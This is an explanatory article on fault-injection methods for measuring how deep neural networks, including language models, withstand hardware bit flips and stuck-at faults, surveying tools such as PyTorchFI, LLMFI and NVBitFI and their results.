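# Fault injection for measuring how deep networks withstand hardware faults

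## What a fault-injection experiment measures

Fault injection tests a computer system by corrupting it on purpose. An engineer changes a bit in a running program, or in the hardware beneath it, and records what happens to the output. The method is older than modern neural networks. Waiting for faults to occur naturally is impractical because a dependable system may run for years between failures (Benso and Di Carlo, 2011, *The Art of Fault Injection*). *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes engineers using fault injection at every layer of an AI system, from the user-facing service down to the hardware. It is the standard tool for studying hardware faults in deep neural networks, and most of the studies collected in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues,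 2023) rely on it.

The usual result of a fault-injection experiment is the percentage of injected faults that changed the network's answer. Interpreting it correctly requires knowing what a fault is, what the experimenter compared, and what the percentage leaves out.

### Where hardware faults come from

A transient fault is a passing disturbance that leaves the device undamaged. Neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from the chip's packaging release charge in the silicon. If enough charge collects at a transistor, a stored bit flips, according to *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective processors at Google. Engineers call this a soft error, and writing a new value to the same place clears it. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering interrupted training runs, also lists shrinking transistors and low operating voltage as causes. According to the paper,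 a soft error can affect anything from one bit to hundreds of lines of memory cells.

Permanent faults are flaws in the chip itself, caused by manufacturing defects, aging or design mistakes. Some weak chips pass the factory's tests and malfunction only after weeks or months of use. The simplest model of a permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, in which a bit always reads 0 (or always 1) whatever the circuit tries to write there. Real faults are often more complicated. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty graphics processors (GPUs) in language-model training, describes partly degraded transistors and wires. These delay the signal, so the circuit latches a wrong value, but only at certain voltages or clock speeds. Engineers call such faults intermittent because the wrong values come and go, even though the flaw is permanent.

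Voltage is partly a choice. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) explains that a wide safety margin prevents these timing errors but greatly reduces efficiency, while a thinner margin raises the rate of wrong bits.

Hardware faults occur regularly at the scale of current data centres. Vavelidou and colleagues cite reports from the largest operators that roughly one device in a thousand has a defect capable of silently corrupting results. Tyagi and colleagues cite Meta, which attributed six interruptions during 54 days of one training run to silent corruption, and Google, which estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

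Most experiments reduce this variety to two models, the stuck-at fault and the bit flip. Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies*, acknowledge that these models miss newer fault mechanisms of very small transistors, such as delays and short pulses, but still consider them good enough for useful studies of networks. Benso and Di Carlo are more suspicious of the bit flip's popularity. Particle strikes do flip bits, which is a good reason to use the model, but experimenters also use it for the weaker reason that it is convenient. They pause the program, change a bit and let the program continue, whereas they would have to keep a permanent fault in place every time the program tried to overwrite it.

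### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which people use as synonyms in everyday speech. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong state it produces inside the system, and a failure is the moment when the service itself goes wrong. For example, a neutron strike is a fault, the wrong number it leaves in memory is an error, and a failure occurs if the network misreads a road sign as a result.

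Many errors never reach the output. The system may contain redundancy, deliberate or not. The program may overwrite the wrong value before reading it, multiply it by zero, or never need it. A fault that leaves the output unchanged for any such reason is called masked.

Papers define "failure" differently, which matters when comparing their figures. For example, *PHOENIX* uses the term only for crashes and hangs and lists silent corruption separately. For neural networks, a broader definition is more useful, in which a failure is whichever wrong output the researchers choose to count.

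Errors can arise, and disappear, at many points in a deep network. The network consists of layers, each of which multiplies a list of input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, often one that replaces every negative result with zero. The layer's outputs, called activations, are the next layer's input. Training sets the weights, which then stay in memory, while the network computes new activations for every input. A flipped bit in a stored weight therefore affects the computation for every input until the weight is rewritten, whereas a flipped bit in an activation normally affects only the current input.

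Ruospo and colleagues point out in their survey that one processing element in real hardware computes many neurons in turn, so a single fault there can corrupt many activations. This is a reason to be cautious about the common argument, which they also report, that networks tolerate faults by nature because they spread their work over many neurons and have more neurons than they need.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

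How much harm a flip can do depends heavily on which bit it hits. Many networks store their numbers in the 32-bit floating-point format, a binary version of scientific notation:

value = (−1)^s × m × 2^(E − 127)

Here s is the sign bit (bit 31), E is the whole number held in the eight exponent bits (bits 30 to 23), and m is a number from 1 up to, but not including, 2, whose digits after the point are held in the 23 fraction bits (bits 22 to 0). The formula applies except when E is 0, which marks zero and extremely small numbers, or 255, which marks infinity and "not a number".

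The number 0.2 is 1.6 × 2⁻³, so E is 124, or 01111100 in binary. The effect of flipping one of these bits depends heavily on which bit it is.

| Bit flipped | Part of the number | 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lowest fraction bit | 0.2, changed by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 22 | highest fraction bit | 0.1375 |
| 23 | lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| 29 | second-highest exponent bit | about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
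| 30 | highest exponent bit | about 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| 31 | sign | −0.2 |

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the general rule that errors in the fraction stay bounded, while a flip in exponent bit j, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the number by 2 to the power 2^j. For bit 30, j is 7 and the factor is 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If 0.2 was a weight, the flip in bit 29 in effect deletes one connection, which may well make no noticeable difference to a large network. But after the flip in bit 30, multiplying the weight by any activation above 5 gives a product too large for the format to hold.

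The effect of a flip depends on the original value as well as the bit's position. For 0.2, bit 30 is 0, and flipping it makes the number enormous. For 3.0, the same bit is 1, and flipping it shrinks the number to about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, practically zero. *TreeFI* (2026) reports 65,536 injections for each of two bit positions, 30 and 27, in the activations of one layer of ResNet8, a small image-recognition network. Flipping the same bit had little or no visible effect on accuracy for some ranges of the original value and caused a steep drop for others. A single failure percentage for "random bit flips" averages over these differences in position and value. When bits are drawn evenly from the 32 positions, on average 23 of every 32 flips land in the fraction and only one in bit 30.

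### One experiment, start to finish

To test an image classifier, for example, the experimenter first runs it on one image without a fault and saves the output, a score for each possible class. This is called the golden run. The experimenter then flips one bit, such as bit 30 of a particular weight in the third layer, runs the network again on the same image, and compares the two outputs. The experimenter restores the weight before the next experiment, because otherwise the faults would accumulate and an outcome could not be attributed to a single fault.

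The comparison sorts the experiment into one of three classes:

- **Masked:** the output matches the golden run.
- **Silent data corruption (SDC):** the output differs, and nothing crashed or gave a warning. The corruption is critical if it changes the classification or detection, and not merely the scores behind it.
- **Detected unrecoverable error (DUE):** the program crashed, hung or stopped with a reported error.

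Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, use the same three classes for large language models, which produce text in small units called tokens. They count an output as SDC if its tokens differ at all from those of the fault-free run. This rule is strict because a sentence can keep its meaning when a word changes, so their SDC share is not directly comparable with a share of changed image labels.

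The golden run is a reference and need not be correct, since networks make mistakes even without hardware faults. If the golden run labels a dog as a cat and the faulty run labels it a dog, the comparison still records an SDC, because the fault changed the output. If accuracy is measured against the true labels instead, this accidental correction raises the network's score.

The comparison also assumes that two fault-free runs would agree. Vavelidou and colleagues make this point about tests for defective processors, where multi-threading and network traffic can disrupt a check against stored results. The same problem arises with a language model that picks its next token partly at random. Unless the experimenter fixes the random choices, some of the differences recorded as SDC will not be caused by the fault. Running the same input twice without a fault is enough to reveal the problem.

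### The parts of a campaign

Researchers can learn very little from one experiment, so they run a campaign of thousands and count the outcomes together. Arlat, Costes and colleagues named the parts of a campaign in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1993). Their scheme, FARM, is still in use and has four parts: faults, activations, readouts and measures. In FARM, "activations" are the inputs and workload that exercise the system, not the output values of neurons.

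Chai and colleagues' study fits the scheme well. Its faults are flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions read. Each run has one to eight faults, with the instruction, register and bit chosen at random. The FARM activations are six language models running standard test sets, including mathematics problems and text summaries. The readouts are the generated text and the way the program ended. The measures computed from these are the shares of masked, SDC and DUE outcomes over 4,000 runs per model, along with task scores such as accuracy. After each run, the software also checks that it injected the planned number of faults, because a fault it failed to inject would otherwise look like one the network masked.

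The result of a fault-injection experiment depends on both the faults and the inputs used. A fault has a type, a location and a time, and Benso and Di Carlo describe the space of possible faults as the product of the three, which is nearly always too large to cover completely. Which of those faults can have an effect depends on the inputs. Benso and Di Carlo give the example of a program with two branches, A and B, and an input that only runs B. Of 1,000 faults spread at random over the code, about half land in A and have no effect. This result is correct for that input but badly misleading about the program in general, because a different input could make the same faults destructive.

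A campaign can detect only the effects that its readouts record. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) records both the tokens and whether an error detector raised an alarm. This splits masked and SDC outcomes into four groups and allows the detector to be evaluated. The length of observation also matters. Arlat and colleagues stress that an event that has not happened when observation ends may still happen later. For example, a corrupted weight that does no harm on one image may change the answer on the next, but an experiment that stops after the first image classifies the fault as masked.

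### A probability with a condition attached

Suppose a campaign ends with a failure fraction of 2%. The figure estimates

P(failure | a fault of the assumed kind has occurred),

where the bar means "given that". The margin of error depends on how many faults the experimenter sampled. Arlat and colleagues were explicit that injection yields conditional probabilities of this sort, and that statements about a whole system's dependability also need the rate at which faults occur. The experimenter supplied every fault by hand. Nothing in the campaign bears on how often nature would have done so.

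The condition that "a fault has occurred" can cover every injected fault or only those that produce an error. Arlat and colleagues separate faults that produce an error from those that stay dormant, and they exclude the dormant ones when they judge a system by its response to errors. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 faults injected into the two-branch program end in failure. That is 5% of all injected faults, but 10% of the roughly 500 that landed in code the program executed. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which denominator a paper used.

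The assumed faults are also random. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip will look for the most damaging ones, so an average over random faults does not measure the worst case.

A failure fraction does not include how often faults occur, and that omission can reverse a conclusion. A processor in orbit and an identical one on the ground may have the same failure fraction for particle-induced flips, but the one in orbit will fail far more often because it is hit far more often. Similarly, if two networks have a failure fraction of 2% and the same fault rate per bit, but one occupies twice as much memory, that network will fail about twice as often. Benso and Di Carlo also warn that a fault that is devastating whenever it occurs may matter little if it is very rare. Converting a failure fraction into failures per hour requires a fault rate for the specific device in its surroundings,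 which has to come from outside the campaign.

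## Injecting faults into weights and neurons

The easiest way to inject a fault is to change the network's own numbers. Software stores a trained network's weights and activations in arrays called tensors, and a few lines of code can overwrite any value in them. This method, called model-level injection, needs no description of the chip and works on whatever processor is available. But the experimenter has to assume how a hardware fault would change those values.

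### Choosing a number and changing it

To corrupt a weight, the experimenter picks a layer, a weight within that layer and a bit within that weight. Ruospo, Bosio and colleagues did this with LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, in *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability depending on their Data Representation* (2020). After a golden run, their program injected faults at a list of such locations, one at a time.

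The way of picking the layer already affects the result. The four layers in that study hold about 3.3 million weights, and 98% of these sit in a single layer. An experimenter who draws weights evenly will put nearly every fault there, while one who first draws a layer and then a weight within it will put only a quarter there. The two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across the image, turned out to be about twice as sensitive as the two fully connected layers, in which each weight links one input to one output. On those figures, drawing layers first would give an overall failure fraction about 1.4 times as high as drawing weights evenly, for the same network and the same kind of fault. Even drawing is the better match for a memory in which every bit is equally likely to flip. PyTorchALFI, a tool that Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023) at Intel describe in *Large-Scale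 Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, can weight the choice of layer accordingly:

probability of layer i = (number of values in layer i) / (number of values in all layers)

The program can overwrite a weight before the run starts, which doesn't slow the run, but it has to change an activation during the run. Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *PyTorchFI*, did this with hooks. A hook is a function that PyTorch, the framework in which the networks run, calls whenever a particular layer finishes. It receives the layer's output, flips a bit in one element and passes the tensor on. The rest of the network runs normally on the wrong value. The researchers decided against adding a layer after every convolution, because that would mean rebuilding each network, and against altering PyTorch's source code, because that would mean a separate version for each type of processor.

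The effect of a bit flip in an activation depends on where the hook is attached. PyTorchFI attaches its hooks to convolutions, which are usually followed by a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a flip hits the sign bit of a positive value, the ReLU turns the result into zero. If a flip changes a negative value but leaves it negative, it has no effect. Flips injected after the ReLU would go straight into the next layer, so two campaigns on "activations" may be measuring the effects of different faults.

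PyTorchALFI also saves the value before and after each fault, along with the direction of the bit flip, so the experimenter can confirm that the hook fired.

### Why weight faults usually do more damage

A wrong weight persists from one input to the next, and it also does more harm within a single input than a wrong input value does. VGG16, a large image classifier, takes 224-by-224-pixel images, and its first layer applies each 3-by-3 filter at all 50,176 positions. One weight in that layer is therefore used in about 50,000 multiplications per image, while one input value is used in at most 576, nine for each of the layer's 64 filters.

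In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) compared faults in weights and activations by flipping random bits at increasing rates and noting the highest rate at which a network lost no accuracy. For VGG16 and ResNet50, both trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, activations tolerated up to 50 times the rate that weights did. In most of the six networks they tested, activations tolerated at least as high a rate as weights. Their intuition is that the large gap comes from the reuse of weights, but they did not test this separately. They also compared fault rates per bit, not numbers of faults. By their count, VGG16 has 135 million weights and 15 million activations, so the same rate puts many more faults into the weights, which probably accounts for some of the factor of 50.

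Injecting one fault at a time avoids this problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MRFI*, flipped single bits in the first layer of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16. Accuracy stayed at 76.49% with an activation fault but fell to 76.34% with a weight fault. In both cases the error spread until nearly every value in the last layers differed from the golden run, so counting changed values is a poor way to judge the damage. The size of the differences was more informative, and it was much greater for weight faults.

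The experimenter chooses how long a weight fault lasts. PyTorchALFI can draw a new fault for each image, each batch or each pass through the test set. A fault that lasts for one image resembles a soft error that the system soon overwrites, while one that lasts for the whole test set resembles a permanent defect. The weights do not change while the network is in use, so an uncorrected bit flip can leave the same wrong number in memory as a stuck-at fault.

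Unlike a bit flip, a stuck-at fault has no effect when the bit already holds the value it sticks at. Ruospo and colleagues describe their LeNet-5 faults as stuck-at faults, but they inverted the chosen bit every time, so all the faults were active. If a fault list included both stuck-at faults for each bit, half of its entries would have no effect, and the failure fraction would be half as large.

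### The tools

Model-level tools differ mainly in how they access activations. Ares adds operations to the inference code of Keras, a framework that ran on top of TensorFlow or Theano. Access was harder for *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020), because TensorFlow represented a network as a graph of operations that could not be changed once built. TensorFI therefore builds a second graph whose operations can corrupt their own outputs, and the program selects between the two graphs at run time. The copied operations run in Python without TensorFlow's optimizations, so injecting a fault added 21 to 131 times the normal running time. Even so, a campaign of 10,000 faults took three to four hours on average.

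*Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020) describes InjectTF, which takes a similar approach. The team could not adapt it to TensorFlow 2, so they designed a new tool, InjectTF2. It runs the network once up to the chosen layer, stores the outputs and starts each faulty run from those outputs. This saves much computation, but the stored values can take up 100 GB. PyTorch's hooks made such copying unnecessary, and all the PyTorch tools in the table use them.

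| Tool | Framework | What it corrupts | Reported cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ares (2018) | Keras | Weights, activations and the internal state of recurrent networks, at a chosen rate per bit | None for weights, under 3.5 times the running time for activations | Memory faults only |
| TensorFI (2020) | TensorFlow | Outputs of operations: flips, zeros or random values | 21 to 131 times the running time | Stored weights |
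| InjectTF, InjectTF2 (2020) | TensorFlow 1, TensorFlow 2 | Outputs of operations (InjectTF) or layers (InjectTF2) | Up to 100 GB of stored outputs (InjectTF2) | Few operation types (InjectTF), no parallel branches (InjectTF2) |
| PyTorchFI (2020) | PyTorch | Weights and convolution outputs: flips, zeros or random values | Under 10 milliseconds per run | Faults in registers |
| GoldenEye (2022) | PyTorch | Values in five number formats, and the data that values share | Almost none for common formats, up to 5 times the running time for newer ones | Calculations that mix formats |
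| MRFI (2023) | PyTorch | Weights and activations, by number of faults or by rate | About 1% on a GPU | Layout of the hardware |
| PyTorchALFI (2023) | PyTorch | Weights or activations, but not both in one run | Builds on PyTorchFI | Layer types other than convolutional and fully connected, unless the user adds them |
| LLMFI (2026) | PyTorch and Hugging Face | Weights, activations and stored context of language models | 10 to 15% | Flips that span several numbers |

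The tools before LLMFI in the table are dated, as are the framework versions they were built for. Mahmoud and colleagues criticized TensorFI for depending on Python 2, which lost official support in January 2020. They tested their own PyTorchFI on PyTorch 1.0 to 1.4, while the LLMFI experiments ran on version 2.6. Anyone using one of the older tools will probably have to repair it first, or use it mainly as a model for new code.

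The same tool can also give very different results under different settings. TensorFI has one mode that injects a single fault per run and another that injects a fault into every type of operation. A recurrent network that recognizes digits failed in less than 1% of runs in the first mode and in about 38% in the second. If a study reports only that it injected bit flips with TensorFI, a reader cannot tell which failure rate to expect.

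The results of injecting faults into individual operations can also depend on how the software implements the network. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments on a traffic-sign classifier, bit flips after additions did more harm than bit flips after multiplications, even though the network contained fewer additions. They attributed this to the way TensorFlow built the network's activation function from several small operations. An addition joined the function's two halves, so every output passed through it. The ranking might have been different if the framework had implemented the function as a single operation.

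Very low fault rates can cause mistakes too. Suppose a layer holds 100,000 values and the rate is one fault per million values. The expected number of faults is 0.1, and a tool that rounds this down to a whole number will inject nothing. MRFI instead draws the number of faults from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events:

number of faults ~ Poisson(number of values × fault rate)

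About one run in ten then contains a fault, as it should. Its designers also calibrated MRFI against a simulator of one particular accelerator.

PyTorchALFI's main contribution is the reusable fault list. It generates every fault before the campaign begins and saves the list, so researchers can inject the same faults into protected and unprotected versions of a network. If the faults differed, some of the protection's apparent benefit could come from the protected version receiving less harmful faults.

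The measured error rate depends on which bits are eligible for injection. In an example from Gräfe and colleagues, VGG16 gave a silently wrong result in 11.8% of runs with one weight fault, but they had injected faults only into the eight exponent bits. If flips in the other 24 bits did no harm, the rate for a bit chosen at random from all 32 would be about 3%.

### Language models

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) presents LLMFI, a fault injector built to study language models. Such a study has to consider when a fault strikes, a question that does not arise with image classifiers. A language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and stores intermediate results in the key-value cache. It then generates one token per pass, using the cache each time. LLMFI separates the pass that produces the first token from the rest of prefill, so it can inject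 a fault during prefill, at the first token or in a later decoding step.

The researchers tested three models released in 2023 and 2024, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B. The 13 tasks were nine sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, two of mathematics problems and two of programming problems. Each trial flipped one bit at a random location, with ten trials per input sample in each setting. The researchers flipped bits in activations to simulate faults in the computing circuits, and in weights to simulate faults in memory. The models always chose the highest-scoring next token, which kept fault-free runs repeatable. The study took about 3,000 GPU hours.

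Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and up to 5.01 points on generative ones. Individual models sometimes lost more. Phi lost 4.65 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and Gemma lost 5.31 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table gives the three-model averages for four of the tasks. ARC consists of school science questions, and GSM8K consists of math word problems.

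| Task | No fault | Prefill: activation / weight | First token: activation / weight | Later step: activation / weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76.31 | 75.73 / 74.93 | 73.41 / 75.82 | 76.22 / 76.31 |
| BoolQ | 83.71 | 82.81 / 82.05 | 79.47 / 83.12 | 83.71 / 83.71 |
| GSM8K | 61.22 | 60.39 / 59.29 | 59.97 / 59.02 | 60.47 / 60.23 |
| HumanEval | 42.43 | 40.18 / 38.23 | 38.48 / 37.43 | 41.99 / 41.85 |

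Every accuracy figure here for a network with faults assumes a fault in every answer. The drops in accuracy also understate how many answers changed, because some faults happened to turn wrong answers into right ones.

In programming tasks, as is usually the case, faults in weights do more damage than faults in activations. With faults during prefill, average accuracy on HumanEval fell from 42.43 to 40.18 for activations and to 38.23 for weights. Huang and colleagues explain that an activation fault affects one pass, while a faulty weight affects every later pass as well. If the activation fault doesn't corrupt the current token, it does little further harm except through whatever entered the cache.

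On multiple-choice questions, the ranking reverses at the first token, where activation faults do more harm than weight faults. Activation faults lowered the BoolQ score by 4.24 points, and weight faults lowered it by 0.59. The first token is usually the answer, so a corrupted activation affects it immediately. The pass also processes just one token of the prompt, so a wrong weight has few chances to do harm.

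The last column needs more caution because some faults came too late to affect the score. A multiple-choice answer is complete after the first token, so later faults could not have changed it. For programs, LLMFI chose a random step from as many as 512, and many answers end well before that. When the experimenters fixed the step instead, faults in early steps did more lasting harm than faults in later ones. In one mathematics problem, faults at most of the tested steps had almost no effect on accuracy, but faults at two steps reduced it by up to 10%. The experimenters suggest that these two steps produce tokens that the reasoning depends on, such as a number used in the calculation.

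Faults also seem harmless when a model is already bad at the task. On XCOPA, which includes questions in Estonian and Haitian Creole, the models were close to guessing, so faults could do little to lower their accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that such tests show almost nothing about resilience.

The effect of a fault also depended on its location. Language models of this kind are stacks of similar units called transformer blocks, and Phi has 32 of them. With activation faults at the first token, Phi's accuracy on ARC stayed between 81.26 and 82.21 when the fault was in one of the first 29 blocks, but fell to between 80.16 and 80.39 when it was in one of the last three. The other models showed the same pattern in their final three or four blocks. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that later blocks can dilute or correct an early error, while an error near the end has few blocks left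 to pass through.

Within the last block, the most vulnerable part was the down-projection, which compresses the block's list of values after an earlier step has expanded it to several times its original length. Faults there reduced accuracy on BoolQ to 76.78% for Phi, 72.13% for DeepSeek and 74.58% for Gemma, 7 to 10 points below the fault-free scores. The expanding step was the most robust part of the block. Huang and colleagues propose that expansion spreads an error thinly and compression concentrates it. This fits the results, but they only compared existing layers and did not test the idea by varying the layers' dimensions.

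Several smaller experiments qualify the main results:

- **Stored context:** flips placed directly in the key-value cache cost only 0.23 to 0.78 points on ARC. Sensitivity varied sharply between neighbouring layers of Phi, with an accuracy of 82.50 for faults in layer 8 and 73.33 in layer 9.
- **Double flips:** many memories use an error-correcting code (ECC) that repairs single flipped bits, so the single-flip results do not apply to them directly. Two flips in the same weight lowered Phi's average over all 13 tasks from 63.97, the figure for one flip, to 61.92.
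- **Mixture-of-experts models:** these use only some of their weights for each token. A larger Phi model of this type lost 0.66 points on ARC to weight faults during prefill, against 1.38 for the ordinary one, because many faults landed in parts that the model did not use.

The timing results also suggested a low-overhead check, which is to generate the first token twice and compare the two. It caught 82.2% of the harmful faults in prefill and first-token activations and delayed the first token by 3.37%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, so both attempts used the same wrong context and could produce the same wrong token.

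### Number formats

Many networks run in shorter formats than the 32-bit one described earlier, and the choice of format can change the result by a factor of ten or more. A fixed-point number has a set number of bits on each side of the binary point. Ruospo and colleagues stored LeNet-5's weights, which all lie between −0.6 and 0.6, in five such formats. The 32-bit version reserved 15 bits for the integer part, although these weights never need them. Flipping the highest of the 15 turns 0.2 into 16,384.2. The 18-bit and 10-bit versions had a single integer bit, and flipping that bit turns 0.2 into 1.2.

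A fault counted as a failure if it changed the network's answer or moved its confidence by more than 5%. The 32-bit fixed-point version failed about ten times as often as the 32-bit floating-point version. In floating point, all the failures came from the eight exponent bits. The 18-bit and 10-bit fixed-point versions failed roughly a tenth as often as floating point. Going down to 6 bits made failures more common again and lowered accuracy by almost 3 points even without faults.

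A number format with a narrow range protects a network, and the number of bits matters less. Reagen and colleagues found that one small network tolerated ten times as many bit flips after they removed an unneeded integer bit and some surplus fraction bits. In the MRFI experiments, 32-bit floating point tolerated fewer faults than fixed-point formats with two or three integer bits, and fitting the range to each layer separately worked best. Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues (2020) also found that the encoding of weights had up to a tenfold effect on fault tolerance. In their tests, networks trained with identical settings differed substantially in fault tolerance, so a result from a single network may not hold for others trained the same way.

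Some newer number formats save space by letting many numbers share part of their encoding. In block floating point, a whole tensor can have a single exponent. One flip in that exponent rescales every number in the tensor, so a single hardware fault appears as thousands of faults in the model. In *GoldenEye*, Mahmoud, Tambe and colleagues injected 1,000 flips per layer into the ordinary values of two image classifiers and another 1,000 into their shared data. The flips in shared data were far more damaging, particularly for block floating point. A tool that corrupts only individual values would miss the most dangerous bits in the format. There are very few of these bits, though, and protecting one register takes much less overhead than protecting an entire tensor.

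For language models, Huang and colleagues used float16, which has five exponent bits. A flip in the highest of these, bit 14, multiplies or divides a number by 65,536. In Phi, this flip reduced accuracy on BoolQ to 62.79, while a flip in any other position left accuracy above 80. They rank the formats from most to least robust as quantized integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. Both bfloat16 and float32 have eight exponent bits, but bfloat16 has only 16 bits in total to float32's 32, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit an exponent bit in bfloat16.

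They also tried protecting Phi by running its down-projections in 8-bit integers. This raised accuracy on ARC from 81.76% to 83.01% when an activation fault occurred at the first token of every answer, but lowered it from 85.20% to 84.39% when there were no faults. On these figures, average accuracy would improve only if such faults affected more than about four answers in ten, which is far more often than they occur on any working computer.

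### What model-level injection cannot reach

Besides doing arithmetic on weights and activations, a processor calculates memory addresses, counts loop iterations, decodes instructions and, on a GPU, schedules thousands of threads. These operations do not appear in the network's tensors, so a model-level tool cannot inject faults into them. A flipped bit in an address can make the processor fetch the wrong weights, or try to access memory the program is not allowed to use, which ends the run. Ruospo and colleagues note that a hardware fault can corrupt instructions and their order of execution as well as data, and that the program may then stop or hang.

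Model-level campaigns miss most crashes, so a low count of detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) is no evidence that the hardware would keep running. PyTorchALFI's DUE figure counts runs that produce infinity or "not a number". A monitor can detect these values, but they may not stop the program.

Injected faults only approximate hardware faults, even in arithmetic. An activation is the result of a long sum of products, and a real fault may strike one of the products or the running total, whereas the tools flip a bit in the final value. Reagen and colleagues suggested representing faults in arithmetic units by altering their inputs and outputs, but their own experiments covered only memory faults.

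The method is appealing because it is fast. Mahmoud and colleagues, who developed PyTorchFI, say that high-level models are four to six orders of magnitude faster than low-level simulation. They accept that their tool cannot inject a fault into a register directly, and suggest translating it into flips in one or more neurons. This requires knowing which neurons a given register fault would corrupt and how, which depends on how the particular chip divides up the work.

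## Injecting faults into instructions and hardware designs

Experimenters have to inject faults closer to the hardware to reach the parts of a processor that a network's tensors don't represent. Each lower level lets them reach more of the chip, but requires more knowledge of the chip and usually more computing time.

| Level | What the experimenter corrupts | What the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
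| Compiler | Results of instructions in the compiler's internal code | A version of the network that the compiler can process |
| Machine instructions | Registers, results and addresses in a running program | The real processor, and a tool that can modify its instructions |
| Microarchitecture | Register files, caches and on-chip memories in a simulator | A simulator that models the chip's internal structure |
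| Register-transfer level (RTL) | Any flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit between clock ticks | The chip's design files |

### Compiler instructions

Many compilers translate a program into an intermediate language called LLVM IR before producing machine instructions. LLVM IR consists of simple instructions (such as add, multiply, load and store) that are not specific to any processor. LLTFI, a fault injector from the University of British Columbia, converts a TensorFlow or PyTorch model into LLVM IR and adds code that corrupts the result of a chosen instruction. The experimenter can corrupt a single product inside a layer, a loop counter or an address calculation without knowing anything about the chip.

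The method's weakness is that no processor runs LLVM IR. Hari, Tsai and colleagues (2017), in *SASSIFI*, point out that the compiler assigns registers and makes its processor-specific optimizations only in the last stage, so the intermediate code and the finished program each contain some instructions that the other lacks. They cite experiments on PTX, Nvidia's own intermediate language, in which register faults were always masked more often than in the machine code, so injecting faults at that level would make the program look safer than it is.

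### Machine instructions on a real GPU

A GPU program consists of functions called kernels. The GPU runs each kernel as thousands of threads, grouped into warps of 32, and distributes the threads over processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors. SASSIFI, which Hari and colleagues built at Nvidia, corrupts the machine instructions of these threads while they run.

The tool first runs the program without a fault and counts how many instructions of each kind the program executes. It then picks random instructions from those it counted, such as the four-millionth floating-point addition. It reruns the program once for each pick, changes a value when the program reaches that instruction, and lets the program finish.

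The experimenter can make three kinds of change. Flipping a bit in a random register imitates a particle strike on the register file, the GPU's fast working storage. Changing an instruction's result imitates a fault in the unprotected circuits that produced it. Sending a correct result to the wrong register or address often did more harm than flipping a bit in the result. Each change to a result can affect one thread or a whole warp, but only hardware simulations or radiation tests can show how often real faults do either.

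Hari and colleagues tested 18 programs, mostly scientific ones, with 1,000 flipped results in each. At least 60% of the flips had no effect, and 0 to 21% caused SDCs, depending on the program. In one small program that trains a neural network, most SDCs came from the kernel that adjusts the weights, though it took only a third of the GPU's running time.

SASSIFI injects register faults only into registers that the program has reserved, but a particle can also strike an unused register, where it does no harm. The results therefore need to be scaled by the fraction of registers in use. CoMD, a molecular-dynamics program, occupied 77% of the registers on average, so the researchers multiplied its SDC share by 0.77, which lowered it from nearly 10% to 7.5%.

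SASSIFI adds its code during compilation, which is a problem for neural networks because much of their GPU code comes from libraries that Nvidia distributes already compiled. *NVBitFI* (Tsai, Hari and colleagues, 2021) solved this by modifying the machine code while the program runs, so it needs no source code. It also saves time by modifying only the kernels it is about to corrupt; SASSIFI had slowed whole programs by factors of 1.02 to 166.

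### Permanent faults at the instruction level

NVBitFI can flip one bit or two adjacent bits in an instruction's result, or replace the result with zero or a random value. For permanent faults, it originally offered only a crude model that flipped a bit in the result of every instruction of one type. But a broken adder affects every type of instruction that uses it, and a broken register affects only the threads that use it.

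Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs*, extended the tool accordingly. They specify a register fault by the multiprocessor, the thread's place on it, the register, the bit, and the value at which the bit is stuck. Whenever an instruction writes to that register from that place, the tool forces the bit to the stuck value. To simulate a faulty arithmetic unit, it corrupts the results of all the instruction types that share the unit.

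Most register faults stopped the program. With LeNet, the digit classifier, 74.8% of faults caused a detected unrecoverable error (DUE) on a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer, and 64.1% did on a desktop RTX 3060 Ti. Another 2.7% and 0.5%, respectively, changed the classification. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of multiprocessors. The Jetson has only one, so all the work passes through the faulty one, whereas the desktop GPU has 38. Both DUE rates are probably higher than they would be for an average register, because the researchers tested only the ten registers that the networks used most.

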